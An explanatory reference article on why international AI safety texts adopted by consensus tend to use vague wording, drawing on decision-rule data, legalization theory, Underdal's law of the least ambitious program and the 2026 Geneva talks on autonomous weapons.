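# How consensus drafting shapes the vagueness of international AI safety commitments

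## How international AI texts are adopted, and what makes one vague

Since 2019 governments have agreed many international texts on artificial intelligence: recommendations, summit declarations, United Nations resolutions, codes of conduct and a very small number of treaties. Most are soft law, so governments have no legal duty to follow them. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts one binding international instrument and classes the rest as soft law. Companies and campaign groups take part in many of the talks, but Natorski (2025) argues in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that states still control the agenda, the wording and the follow-up.

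Many of these texts are vague. In February 2026, 86 countries and two international organisations endorsed a declaration at the AI summit in New Delhi, and Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) noted that it contained no concrete commitments. Most international AI texts pass by consensus, and this is a common explanation for their vagueness. Any participating state can hold up a sentence it dislikes, so the drafters soften the sentence until nobody objects. That explanation may well be right, but checking it requires knowing what the other procedures are and having a way to measure vagueness that doesn't depend on whether the reader likes the text.

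### The adoption rules, and what a dissenting state can do under each

A text is adopted by consensus when no participant formally objects, so it needs neither a vote nor every state's active support. According to InforMEA, a UN-run portal on environmental treaties, the presiding officer judges from the discussion that agreement is near, asks whether there is consensus, and declares the matter decided if no one speaks up. A state that wants to block the text therefore has to object in front of everyone. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* describes a milder option, which is to let the text through and then put reservations on the record.

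An objection blocks a text in a forum that can act only by consensus. In the UN General Assembly, one request for a vote ends the consensus, but the text may still pass in the vote that follows. The Arms Trade Treaty went through both kinds of forum in 2013. As Dipublico's *What is the Meaning of “Consensus” in International Decision Making?* recounts, the negotiating conference had to adopt the treaty by consensus, and Syria, Iran and North Korea objected. Some delegations argued that the support of an overwhelming majority was enough for consensus, but they didn't prevail. A few days later, the General Assembly adopted the treaty by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions.

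Unanimity is stricter than consensus, although diplomats often use the two words interchangeably. It requires every participant to vote or sign in favour, so a reluctant state can block a text by withholding its vote, without speaking or even attending. Under consensus, a lukewarm government can let a text pass by staying silent.

Under a simple majority rule, a text passes with more than half the votes. A qualified majority rule requires more, often two thirds or a share weighted by population. Article 18 of the United Nations Charter gives each member of the General Assembly one vote and sets a two-thirds threshold for important questions. States that vote against a text or abstain cannot block it if it reaches the threshold. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), a resolution on weapons that pick and attack targets without further human action, passed with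 164 votes in favour, 6 against and 7 abstentions.

Assembly resolutions are recommendations, so the six states that voted no don't have to follow this one, whereas an outvoted government in the European Union has to obey the law it opposed. The main argument for consensus at the UN is that a text that binds nobody is most likely to be implemented if everybody accepted it. According to the United Nations guide, states outside the majority are less likely to act on the result. The guide also gives an older figure of roughly 80% for the share of Assembly resolutions that pass by consensus, but consensus is much less common on disarmament. In its 2025 session, the Assembly's disarmament committee adopted 63 drafts, of which 49 went to a recorded vote, according to the United Nations' tally.

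Open signature requires no collective decision. A group drafts a text, and other states may sign it, join later or ignore it. In July 2026, for example, 29 countries signed the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai (Xinhua, *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Summit declarations are a hybrid, because the host negotiates the wording with the governments attending and each then decides whether to endorse it. No government has a formal veto, but one whose absence would make the text nearly worthless can bargain as if it had one.

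### How often negotiators use each rule

Helmut Breitmeier, Oran Young and Michael Zürn coded the decision rules of international environmental regimes. A regime is the cluster of treaties, bodies and practices around one problem. *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program* (Hovi and Sprinz, 2006) reproduces their counts in two columns, one for the rules in the treaties and one for the rules that negotiators followed in practice.

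| Decision rule | In the treaty | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 330 (20%) | 754 (58%) |
| Unanimity | 443 (27%) | 275 (21%) |
| Qualified majority | 360 (22%) | 104 (8%) |
| Simple majority | 55 (3%) | 15 (1%) |
| Other weighted or unweighted voting | 47 (3%) | 5 (under 1%) |
| Right to opt out or file an objection | 166 (10%) | 95 (7%) |
| No decision rule | 233 (14%) | 43 (3%) |
| Total | 1,634 | 1,291 |

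Consensus and unanimity together make up 47% of the rules on paper and 79% of the practice. Qualified majority goes the other way, from 22% to 8%. It looks as if negotiators who are entitled to vote mostly choose not to. (The totals differ and more than one rule can apply to the same part of a regime, so the table cannot show which particular bodies switched.)

Some treaties build this preference in. Under the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, the parties must first try for consensus on an amendment. If that fails, three quarters of those present and voting can adopt it. Consensus under such a rule differs from consensus in a forum where nobody can call a vote, because the last objector knows that the others can go ahead. Readers therefore need to know what would have happened if consensus had failed, which the label "adopted by consensus" leaves out.

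### Binding, precise and checked are three separate properties

People who call an AI declaration "weak" may mean that it has no legal force, its wording is loose, or nobody will notice a breach. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) gave these properties the names still used for them. *Obligation* is whether a rule legally binds the parties. *Precision* is whether it unambiguously defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. *Delegation* is whether the parties have authorized a third party, such as a court or a secretariat, to interpret and apply the rule. Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others.

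Binding texts can be very vague. Most of the substantive commitments in the 1985 ozone convention are general exhortations. Article VI of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges the parties to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on disarmament, which states can do for decades without disarming. The labour agreement attached to the North American Free Trade Agreement required the parties to "provide for high labor standards", which almost any government would claim to do.

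Non-binding texts can also be precise. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a settlement on security and human rights between the Cold War blocs, was explicitly not legally binding. Abbott and colleagues class it among the precise texts, though in their prose they call it "moderately precise". Agenda 21, the environmental programme of the 1992 Rio summit, is long, detailed and non-binding.

A similar mismatch turns up in national AI rules, where definitions were most exact when the least depended on them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 59 instruments that contain at least one substantive provision on general-purpose AI but never define it, and four that define it but do not regulate it.

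Vague wording does less harm when someone has the authority to decide what it means. The Treaty of Rome prohibited agreements that distort competition in the common market, which could mean almost anything, but European judges and regulators developed it into a detailed body of law. Most international bodies have no such court, so the governments that a vague commitment is meant to restrain usually interpret it themselves. Precision therefore matters more in agreements between states than in domestic law.

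However, a precise rule can be less strict than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally go 50 miles per hour. A 55-mile-per-hour limit is precise but changes nothing, while "drive slowly" might get them down to 40. An international text can likewise contain a precise commitment that every signatory already meets.

### Three ways to soften a sentence

In *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, Linos and Pegram call language firm if it is precise and free of options and conditions, and flexible if it is imprecise, optional or conditional. Their example of a firm duty is to destroy 1000 tons of a dangerous chemical. A state that destroys 500 tons has plainly failed. To win over a reluctant government, negotiators can make the duty imprecise, optional or conditional.

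Drafters can weaken a duty to destroy 1000 tons of a chemical in three ways. They can make a term vague, so that the duty is to destroy "substantial quantities". A state that destroys only 500 tons will then say that this is substantial. They can make the duty optional by replacing "shall" with "may" or "shall make efforts to". The text still specifies 1000 tons, but a state that stopped at 500 can claim to have tried. Or they can add a caveat, so that the state must destroy 1000 tons only if this is consistent with its national security needs. Any dispute is then about those needs, and the state holds most of the evidence.

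All three are common in real treaties, often in the same sentence. The articles of the International Monetary Fund require members to "endeavor" to direct economic policy towards certain ends, with due regard to circumstances, combining an option with a caveat. The UN climate convention requires parties to act on emissions, but only after taking account of their own development priorities and circumstances.

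Flexible wording is different from the formal flexibility devices that Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, surveys, such as reservations, escape clauses and rights of withdrawal. Those are very common too; one study that Helfer cites found an exit clause in 60% of a random sample of 142 treaties. But a state has to invoke them, usually in writing and at a particular moment, and the other parties can see it do so. A vague phrase is available to every party all the time, and no one has to announce that they are using it. That makes it cheaper for the reluctant state and harder for anyone else to catch. (Whether governments really behave differently under firm and flexible wording is an empirical question, and Linos and Pegram found that they do.)

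### A five-question test

Comparing AI declarations with arms treaties calls for a yardstick that works on both. The following test is this reference's own device, not an established scale. It applies to a single sentence. Can a reader tell from it:

1. who must act;
2. what they must do;
3. at what threshold or in what quantity;
4. by when;
5. who checks?

Each clear answer earns one point. An answer given elsewhere in the same text also counts if the sentence plainly depends on it. If an option or a caveat makes an answer unclear, that answer earns no point. "Each party shall destroy 1000 tons" gets three points because it doesn't set a deadline or say who checks compliance. Replacing the figure with "substantial quantities" lowers the score to two. "Shall make efforts to destroy 1000 tons" also gets two, because the required act is unclear. The original sentence would get all five points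 if it included a date and an inspectorate.

The first four questions break precision into parts, and the fifth is a rough proxy for delegation. The questions leave out obligation so that a binding and a non-binding text can get the same score. They resemble the advice in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), a study of company pledges to the US government, which recommends clear wording, clear targeting and public verification. The study singles out "protect children" as too vague to assess.

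One sentence in the New Delhi declaration, as Daily Sabah quotes it, begins "Advancing secure, trustworthy and robust AI is foundational to building trust" and goes on to the benefits for society and the economy. It scores zero because nobody in particular has to advance anything, and "secure", "trustworthy" and "robust" come with no measure. Strictly speaking, it is an opinion rather than a commitment, and few governments would dispute it.

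The other comes from the European Union's 2024 AI Act. Article 52 names an actor, the provider of a general-purpose model, and an act, notifying the European Commission when the model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities. It also sets a deadline, requiring notification without delay and within two weeks. Article 51 supplies a number by presuming high-impact capabilities once training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. The Commission supervises compliance, so the commitment scores five out of five.

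The comparison is a bit unfair to the New Delhi text. Nearly every international text, including the strictest treaties, has some sentences that score zero, usually in the preamble, so one vague sentence doesn't make the whole text vague. A high score also doesn't mean that a sentence requires much. The AI Act sentence is precise, but it is about sending a notice, which is not very demanding.

### The main AI texts

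The table below groups the main texts by adoption rule. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) explains that recommendations by the OECD, whose members are mostly rich democracies, and by UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, are addressed to governments but do not bind them. The Council of Europe's convention binds only those that ratify it. The companies that made pledges at the Seoul summit are what *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) calls "self-selected participants", and each can revise its own pledges alone. The most recent entry is the mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on autonomous weapons, which states agreed in Geneva in November 2026. Løvold (2026) reported this wording from the conference in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*.

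| Text | Year | Adoption rule | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | 2019, revised 2024 | Consensus of members | Non-binding |
| UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | 2021 | Consensus | Non-binding |
| G7 Hiroshima Process principles and code of conduct | 2023 | Consensus of seven states and the EU | Non-binding |
| First UN General Assembly resolution on AI | 2024 | Consensus | Non-binding |
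| UN Global Digital Compact | 2024 | Consensus | Non-binding |
| Geneva mandate on autonomous weapons | 2026 | Consensus | Status of the future instrument unsettled |
| UN General Assembly resolution 80/57 on autonomous weapons | 2025 | Majority vote | Non-binding |
| EU AI Act | 2024 | Qualified majority of governments, plus the European Parliament | Binding |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | 2024 | Consensus on the draft, then open signature | Binding once ratified |
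| Bletchley Declaration | 2023 | Negotiated, then endorsed state by state | Non-binding |
| New Delhi Declaration | 2026 | Negotiated, then endorsed state by state | Non-binding |
| Seoul company commitments | 2024 | Open signature by companies | Non-binding |
| World AI Cooperation Organization agreement | 2026 | Open signature by states | Treaty |

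## Why giving every state a veto produces vague wording

The best-known argument that consensus weakens agreements comes from the study of fisheries. In a 1980 book on how governments managed fish stocks in the North-East Atlantic, the political scientist Arild Underdal proposed the "law of the least ambitious program". According to this law, when states can regulate something only if all the significant parties agree, they will adopt only "measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party".

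Hovi and Sprinz list the assumptions behind the law: every state that a decision covers must consent to it, governments choose by weighing the consequences they expect, and each government cares only about its own gains and losses. Underdal added the condition that the parties judge the measure "only on its own merits". In practice, other governments can argue with a reluctant state, pay it, threaten it or offer it a concession on another issue. Underdal accepted this but thought that the process still favoured whoever opposed new collective action.

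In 1998 Underdal narrowed the law to pivotal states, whose absence would make an agreement largely ineffective. The others can go ahead without a state that isn't pivotal. Which states are pivotal depends on the subject. Hovi and Sprinz point out that the Kyoto Protocol on climate change came into force even though the United States had repudiated it. Only a few countries develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, so an agreement on it would have few pivotal states. But in a forum that can act only by consensus, even a country with no AI developers can block the text.

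Taken alone, the law of the least ambitious program predicts weak commitments but doesn't explain vague ones. Hovi and Sprinz call a program more ambitious if it involves more parties, more issues, stricter regulation or more supranational authority, and they don't include precision. A weak commitment can therefore be as clear as a 55-mile-per-hour speed limit. People easily miss this because weak and vague wording so often appear together. Guzman (2012), in *Against Consent*, writes that states often reach consent only by weakening an agreement's content, and then immediately quotes the legal scholar Eric Rosand on "highly ambiguous or empty provisions". Weak content and ambiguous wording are different problems, and it takes a further step to explain how the first leads to the second.

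### What happens if the talks fail

Two theories look much like Underdal's but predict a different winner. Tsebelis (2002), in *Veto Players*, writes mainly about national politics. A veto player is anyone whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo, such as the US Senate or a party in a coalition government. The outcomes that could replace the status quo, because every veto player would accept them, make up its "winset". Extra veto players, or greater distance between them, tend to shrink that set until large changes become impossible. An actor who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer picks its favourite from whatever remains. (A host who presents the final draft on the last day of a summit has some of this power.)

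When every state has a veto, the status quo has the advantage, whatever it is. Tsebelis argues that having many veto players keeps budget deficits high in countries where they have usually been high, such as Italy, and low where they have usually been low, such as Switzerland. The European Union's attempt to reform its treaties fits this pattern. According to König and Finke (2007), the 25 governments that each held a veto after the 2004 enlargement settled on a modest text that kept as many of the old treaty's provisions as it changed.

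Scharpf (1988) argues in *The Joint-Decision Trap* that the European Community and West Germany's federal system held on to widely criticised policies because central decisions depended directly on the member governments, which had to agree unanimously or nearly so. The Community's farm policy is the main example. France wanted access to a larger market, and West Germany wanted to keep its high farm prices. The compromise gave both what they wanted, and the Community bought whatever farmers couldn't sell. Surpluses piled up, and the annual subsidy rose from just over 6 billion ECU, the Community's accounting currency, in 1976 to 16.5 billion in 1984. By then the governments understood the problem, but they made only partial repairs because any one member satisfied with the policy could block further change.

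The explanation depends on the reversion point, which is what applies if negotiators fail to agree. When states first take up a subject, failure leaves each free to act alone. If the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons collapse, for instance, each state would keep deciding for itself. Underdal's law assumes this kind of reversion. In an established organisation, failure usually leaves the existing common policy in place, so any state can use its veto to preserve that policy. States can also use the veto to preserve the consensus rule itself. Petri and Karlas (2025), in *Climate Negotiations Under Scrutiny*, found that the need for consensus was the biggest obstacle to reforming how climate negotiators make decisions.

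### Five states and a testing rule

Suppose five states are negotiating how strictly developers must test new AI models before release. None of them currently requires any tests. Each state prefers stricter rules up to a limit and will reject anything stricter. On a scale of strictness, the limits are 2, 5, 6, 8 and 9.

Under consensus, the five states agree on 2, because one state rejects anything higher and all five prefer 2 to 1. If four votes are enough, the result is 5. A simple majority results in 6, as does an agreement among three states without the two most reluctant ones. A binding majority vote, as in the European Union, would also bind those two states to 6, while a nonbinding recommendation would achieve about as much as the agreement among three.

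A strict rule that covers few models may do less good than a lax rule that covers them all. A crude way to compare them is to multiply strictness by the participants' share of frontier AI. If all five states have equal shares, the group of three scores 6 × 0.6 = 3.6, against 2 × 1.0 = 2.0 for consensus. But if the most reluctant state holds 60% and the others hold 10% each, the same group scores 6 × 0.3 = 1.8, less than consensus.

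| Who takes part | Strictness | Delivered, equal shares | Delivered, most reluctant state holds 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 2 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| The four keenest | 5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| The three keenest | 6 | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| The two keenest | 8 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| The keenest alone | 9 | 1.8 | 0.9 |

When states have equal shares of the industry, the best choice is to leave out only the most reluctant one. Leaving out more states to get a stricter rule achieves less. If the most reluctant state holds 60% of the industry, leaving it out gains nothing, and if it holds more, consensus beats every group without it. This illustrates Underdal's 1998 refinement, that the state's veto comes from its share of the industry and exists even if no procedure grants it.

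The multiplication assumes that half the coverage brings half the benefit. Gaps in coverage would matter more than that if a single untested model could do damage worldwide, and less if outside developers adopted the group's standard to sell in its markets.

### Why "appropriate testing" can beat a precise 2

"Each state shall test every frontier model to level 2 before release" scores four out of five on the five-question test, losing a point only because it doesn't name anyone to check compliance. It would score the same if it required level 6. Bargaining the level down from 6 to 2 dilutes the commitment, but dilution doesn't make wording vague, however far it goes.

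"Each state shall carry out appropriate testing" gets only two points, for the actor and the act. Yet all five states may prefer it to the precise 2. The most reluctant government can do as little as it likes and call that appropriate. The keenest government would be embarrassed to endorse a precise 2, which it considers far too low, and opponents of tougher rules at home could quote the text against it. With the vaguer wording, it can tell its public that "appropriate" means a 9. Every government can sign without conceding anything or changing what it does.

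States that settle for vague wording lose whatever the precise rule would have achieved. A rule set at 2 would have moved all five states up from 0 and given each some assurance that its rivals were testing too. A government willing to go to 8 alongside others may well stay at 0 if it cannot tell what "appropriate" means to them.

Diplomats use the term "constructive ambiguity" for wording chosen so that parties who disagree can each read it their own way. For example, according to Time's *The Uses and Abuses of Ambiguity*, the wording of the 1978 Camp David accords let Israel and Egypt each proclaim agreement while holding different views of what the words meant, and accompanying letters spelled out some of the differences. Such ambiguity can last for decades. In its communiqués with China, the United States "acknowledged" the Chinese position on Taiwan, but readers of the Chinese version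 can take the verb to mean that Washington agreed.

A veto leads to vague wording only if the governments also want a text that everyone signs, even one that settles little. Patterson and Patterson (1994), in *The Road from GATT to MTO*, a history of the world trade rules, quote an observation that the political pressure to obtain signatures often outweighed the need for real understanding. Negotiators hoped that the differences they had hidden with vague wording would never matter, or that somebody would resolve them later. This pressure has the most effect when no precise rule is acceptable to all. If the most reluctant of the five states had a limit of 0, Underdal's law would predict no testing rule at all, and a government that had promised to return with a text could get only a vague one.

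The legal scholar Philip Allott described treaties as disagreement reduced to writing, a phrase Klabbers (2025) takes as the title of *Disagreement Reduced to Writing*. Klabbers notes that compromise can often settle disagreements over interests, but much less easily those over values. If so, dilution and ambiguity should tend to appear in different sentences. Governments arguing about costs can dilute a commitment by agreeing on a number between their positions, while those that disagree about what is fair, or about which rights people have, cannot easily compromise and are more likely to choose an ambiguous word that covers both positions.

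### When a veto protects a strong rule

Hovi and Sprinz give four reasons why Underdal's law applies less widely than people often assume. The simplest is that some bodies decide by vote instead of requiring unanimity. The International Whaling Commission can amend its main schedule of rules with three quarters of the votes cast. In the late 1980s, European governments could not agree to require catalytic converters in small cars while the decision had to be unanimous. A switch to majority voting, along with other factors, made an ambitious rule possible.

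The remaining reasons apply even where every state has a veto. One is that an existing rule may stay in force when states fail to agree. The least enthusiastic party can block a new rule, but once the rule exists, the most enthusiastic party can block its removal. In 1990, any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council could have stopped the sanctions against Iraq. Once the sanctions were in place, lifting them took at least nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto, so any of the same five could keep them in place.

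A veto can also preserve an ambitious arrangement when the proposed change would weaken it. At the European Union's treaty conference of 1996 and 1997, the United Kingdom proposed limiting governments' liability for breaking Community law and curbing the powers of the European Court of Justice. Several governments were sympathetic, but changing the treaty required unanimity, so the more ambitious arrangement stayed in place.

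The last is the order of voting. Two states might both prefer either of two programs to no agreement, with one favoring the strict program and the other the lax one. If they vote on the strict program first, the state that favors the lax one vetoes it, knowing that the other will then settle for the lax program. If they vote on the lax program first, the state that favors the strict one can safely veto it, and the strict program passes. Voting on the lax program first works only if both states prefer the strict program to no agreement. It would not help the five states with their testing rule, because the most reluctant of them would rather have no rule than a 3.

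A veto also protects wording that states have already adopted. Diplomats call such wording "agreed language" and like to copy it, because changing a phrase reopens the old bargain and gives every state another chance to object. If states adopted a precise 2, a government that later wanted less could not lower it alone, but the most reluctant state could also block every attempt to raise it to 3. States that want an 8 therefore have another reason to prefer "appropriate", which they can later try to reinterpret.

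Vague phrases get the same protection, however. If one declaration calls for "appropriate testing", a government that wants a number in the next one has to persuade every other government to give up wording they have already accepted. This is usually custom rather than law, since a new declaration can in principle use any wording. Even so, a vague phrase may well remain after the disagreement that produced it has ended.

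### Unequal vetoes and standing aside

The argument so far assumes that every state's objection carries equal weight. Steinberg (2002), in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?*, found otherwise when he studied consensus in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO). Governments launched rounds of trade talks by bargaining within the rules, with roughly balanced results. But they closed the rounds, which is when the binding commitments emerged, through bargaining that relied on power from outside the rules. The European Community and the United States dominated the agenda. Steinberg calls this "organized hypocrisy" because it kept up the principle of equal states while letting the strongest shape the outcome. *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005) also observes that some members are less able than others to maintain a veto.

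The WTO's agreement on intellectual property shows how pressure on reluctant states can affect a text. According to Guzman, developing countries accepted the agreement because it was a condition of WTO membership, and most would have preferred not to have it. Yet it contains specific figures, such as a minimum patent term of twenty years. The least enthusiastic parties did not get their way on strictness or wording, though Guzman adds that compliance has been a major issue since. Consensus texts are therefore likely to be vaguest where the reluctant states are powerful. This is a problem for frontier AI, where the pivotal states are also among the hardest to pressure.

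A chair may be able to handle weaker objections by asking the objectors to stand aside. *Unanimity or standing aside?* (Rietig, Peringer and colleagues, 2023) recommends this for the UN climate talks, which use consensus only because the parties never agreed on how to take decisions (Carbon Brief, *The challenge of consensus decision making in UN climate negotiations*). Under the proposal, the chair first listens to the objecting state and tries to meet its concerns. If the state still objects, the chair asks whether it can live with the decision. A state that stands aside puts its opposition on record and lets the text pass. Under the proposal, a state should block a decision only if it would undermine the purpose or integrity of the talks.

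Most chairs of the climate talks have let any objection block a decision, but a few have overridden objections. In Cancún in 2010, Bolivia was the only country to formally object to the final agreements, which it thought were too weak. The conference president, Patricia Espinosa, replied that consensus "does not mean that one country has the right of veto" and declared the agreements adopted. In Doha two years later, the conference president approved the text without recognising Russia's request to speak. Russia then blocked the start of work at the next round of talks, which Rietig and colleagues suggest may have been retaliation.

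Inviting states to stand aside is more polite than ignoring them and probably safer. It should work best with governments that dislike a sentence only mildly or that have obtained something else in exchange. It helps much less with a pivotal state. The most reluctant of the five states might choose not to block a 5 and still test only to level 2. Rietig and colleagues draw on precedents and on fourteen years of observing the climate talks, but they don't compare the wording of texts, so it is only a guess that the practice would make commitments more precise.

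### Other reasons why a text might be vague

Technical uncertainty, rather than the need for consensus, could explain the vagueness. If nobody can reliably measure how dangerous a model is, drafters may leave out a threshold because they don't know where to set it. That is a reasonable explanation for a missing number, but a much weaker one for a missing deadline or for not saying who checks compliance. The European Union also set a threshold of 10²⁵ operations in the AI Act despite this uncertainty.

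Domestic politics may also matter. A government might want credit for signing without fighting its own industry or passing a new law. Scharpf expects elected officials at every level to respond to interest groups, and argues that governments bring their own institutional interests to joint decisions. Such a government would want a vague sentence even if no other state objected to a precise one.

The effect of non-binding form is harder to predict. Drafters may take less care over words that create no legal duty, or governments may accept precise words because a breach has no legal consequences. The Helsinki Final Act suggests that the second can happen. The veto may also be why a text is non-binding. Guzman describes soft law as the main way states work around the need for consent, so a reluctant state may have agreed only on condition that the text be non-binding. Comparing only non-binding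 texts would miss that part of the veto's influence.

Finally, governments may prefer vague wording because it leaves them room to adapt. AI changes quickly, and Scharpf's argument implies that a precise rule will fit worse over time if every member must agree to amend it. Drafters could reasonably avoid numbers for that reason, but they could also write a precise rule and add a review date, or let a technical body update the figure. The veto strengthens this reason for vagueness, since precision is less risky where a majority can change the rule later.

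| Possible cause | What the texts should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Every state has a veto | More precise wording on the same subject when states vote or the reluctant ones stay out; drafts that lose precision where a state objected | Voted and small-group texts that are just as vague |
| Technical uncertainty | Missing thresholds under every adoption rule, which appear as measurement improves | Precise thresholds in other texts of the same date; missing deadlines and checkers |
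| Domestic politics | Vague wording where a government would need a new law or would upset a strong industry; changes after elections | Equal vagueness on points that nobody at home opposes |
| Non-binding form | Binding texts that are more precise than non-binding ones under the same adoption rule | Vague treaties alongside precise declarations |
| Room to adapt | Vague clauses with review dates, or with a body that can fill in the details | Vague clauses that nobody has a way to update |

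Several of these causes can make the same sentence vague. States also do not choose adoption rules at random. Sponsors may call a vote because they have given up on persuading the objectors, and small groups often consist of governments that already agreed. Texts from either might have been more precise under any rule. The most informative comparisons are between texts that the same states adopted on the same subject under different rules, or between versions of a text from before and after an objection.

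## Autonomous weapons talks in Geneva

Negotiators seldom publish the successive drafts of an international AI text. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons are an exception, so outsiders can see many of the words added or removed between versions, and often which government objected to them.

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive injury or strike indiscriminately. Its restrictions are in five protocols on particular kinds of weapon. The convention's 128 parties act only by consensus, which in practice gives each of them a veto. They last banned a weapon in 1995, when they outlawed blinding lasers. Governments that wanted to ban landmines and cluster munitions altogether went outside the convention to do it.

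### Eleven principles and a "set of elements"

According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, experts met informally to discuss these weapons in 2014, 2015 and 2016. The parties then set up a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all of them, which has met every year since.

In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles that the group had drafted, none of which defines an autonomous weapon. The first is that international humanitarian law, the law on how wars are fought, applies fully to autonomous weapons. Others are that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, that states should consider the risk of terrorists acquiring autonomous weapons, and that the technology should not be anthropomorphised. The last is that the convention is an appropriate place to deal with the issue.

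The principle closest to a rule on human control is that "human-machine interaction", which may take various forms, should ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law. It scores zero on the five-question test because it doesn't specify who must act, and almost any arrangement of people and machines counts as interaction. The principle on legal reviews scores two because it has states determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. The drafters took this sentence, the most precise in the 2019 text, almost unchanged from Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that many of the parties had already accepted as law.

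In 2023 the parties gave the group a new mandate to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (reprinted in United Nations, 2025). An element is roughly a clause that could go into a later agreement. An instrument can be a treaty, a political declaration or a set of guidelines. Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks and favours a treaty, objected that anything short of a mandate to negotiate binding rules was no meaningful advance. But the ambiguity let governments that wanted a treaty and governments that opposed one work on the same document for three years.

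### What the September 2026 report lost

The chair of the expert group on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text" that the group revised. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version of 18 December, lists wording on which the group had "provisionally found consensus". It begins with the condition that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". This common negotiating rule lets governments make concessions without being bound by them if the rest of the bargain falls through. It also lets any party reopen any paragraph on the last night, when the others have the least time to resist.

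The group's last session began on 31 August 2026, and its mandate expired that Friday, 4 September. That evening the chair proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic fiction that lets a meeting run past its deadline. The group adopted its report early on Saturday, although the chair later gave the date as Friday. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours on the final day revising the document. The UN had switched off its cameras, and civil society observers had to leave. The two delegations each had about ten legal experts, nearly double the number many other countries had sent.

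Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) lists what was removed and blames "certain states, including Russia and the United States". The chair gave his own summary to a preparatory meeting the following week, and an automatic transcript of it is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The table compares these accounts with the December wording.

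| Subject | Rolling text, December 2025 | Report, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stages covered | States must take the rules into account in "design, development, and use" | No references to design and development |
| Ethics | "due regard for ethical considerations" | No reference |
| Applicable law | "international law, in particular IHL" (humanitarian law) | Only humanitarian law, according to Human Rights Watch; "international law applicable in armed conflict", according to the chair |
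| Human role | "human judgement and control" | "control and human judgement" |
| Predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability | No reference | No reference |

The last row looks odd because Human Rights Watch counts those four terms among the removals, yet none of them is in the December text. Since the Washington Post found that the two delegations struck out "predictable" and "reliable" on the final day, the words must have been added to a draft during 2026 and then removed. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists several drafts: a new rolling text from June, a draft report from July and a revised draft dated 3 September. On these four points, the report therefore lost a good deal compared with the draft that most governments were ready to accept that week, but nothing compared with the December text.

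The two accounts of the applicable law also differ, and the debate earlier in the week suggests why. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript, Bangladesh defended the broad reference to international law because human rights law and international criminal law may also apply to the use of these weapons. Israel wanted to mention only humanitarian law, so that the text would not bring in obligations from other areas of law. The United States proposed a compromise based on the convention's preamble, which Britain and Canada supported. Britain's wording was "the rules of international law applicable in armed conflict".

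The chair's summary uses nearly the same phrase. If the report does too, its scope is narrower than in December but wider than Human Rights Watch suggests. Panama argued in the same debate that humanitarian law isn't the only law that applies in wartime. Governments that agree with Panama can read the phrase to include human rights, while Israel can read it as covering little beyond humanitarian law.

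Most of the other cuts weakened the report without making it vaguer. Rules on the use of a weapon cover less than rules on its design and use, but they are just as clear. "Ethical considerations" was one of the vaguest phrases in the draft, so removing it arguably did not make the text less precise. The more serious loss is a provision on AI-selected targets. According to the Washington Post investigation that IANS summarises, it would have required people to check these targets before forces attacked them, which specified both an action and a deadline.

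### Whether control has to be human

The report still requires some human role, and delegations spent much of the last week on its wording. The chair had proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement". In the new order, "human" no longer clearly applies to "control".

Israel's delegate welcomed the change, explaining that some readers might take the old phrase to mean that a person must keep continuous control of the weapon while it operates, whereas people can also exercise judgement when they design the system, plan the mission or decide to activate the weapon. Britain argued that human control is only one part of a wider set of controls. Portugal had objected that morning that control must be inherently human. Greece and Canada preferred the old wording but accepted the new. Greece did so because the rest of the paragraph made clear that humans exercise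 the control, and Canada did so on condition that the second part of the paragraph stayed in.

This is a clear case of constructive ambiguity, and it worked immediately. Human Rights Watch summarized the report as affirming that "human control and judgment are required", which puts "human" back before "control", where Israel didn't want it.

Singapore, like Russia and the United States, was reluctant to specify human control. It opposed a proposal that people should be able to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Its delegate said an air-defence weapon may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, which is too little time for anyone to intervene meaningfully. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes humanitarian law and wanted a stronger text, agreed that the law doesn't always require direct control of the weapon. In its view,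 people must control the weapon's *effects* in a particular attack. Part of the difficulty with the proposed wording was therefore technical, and would have existed under majority voting too.

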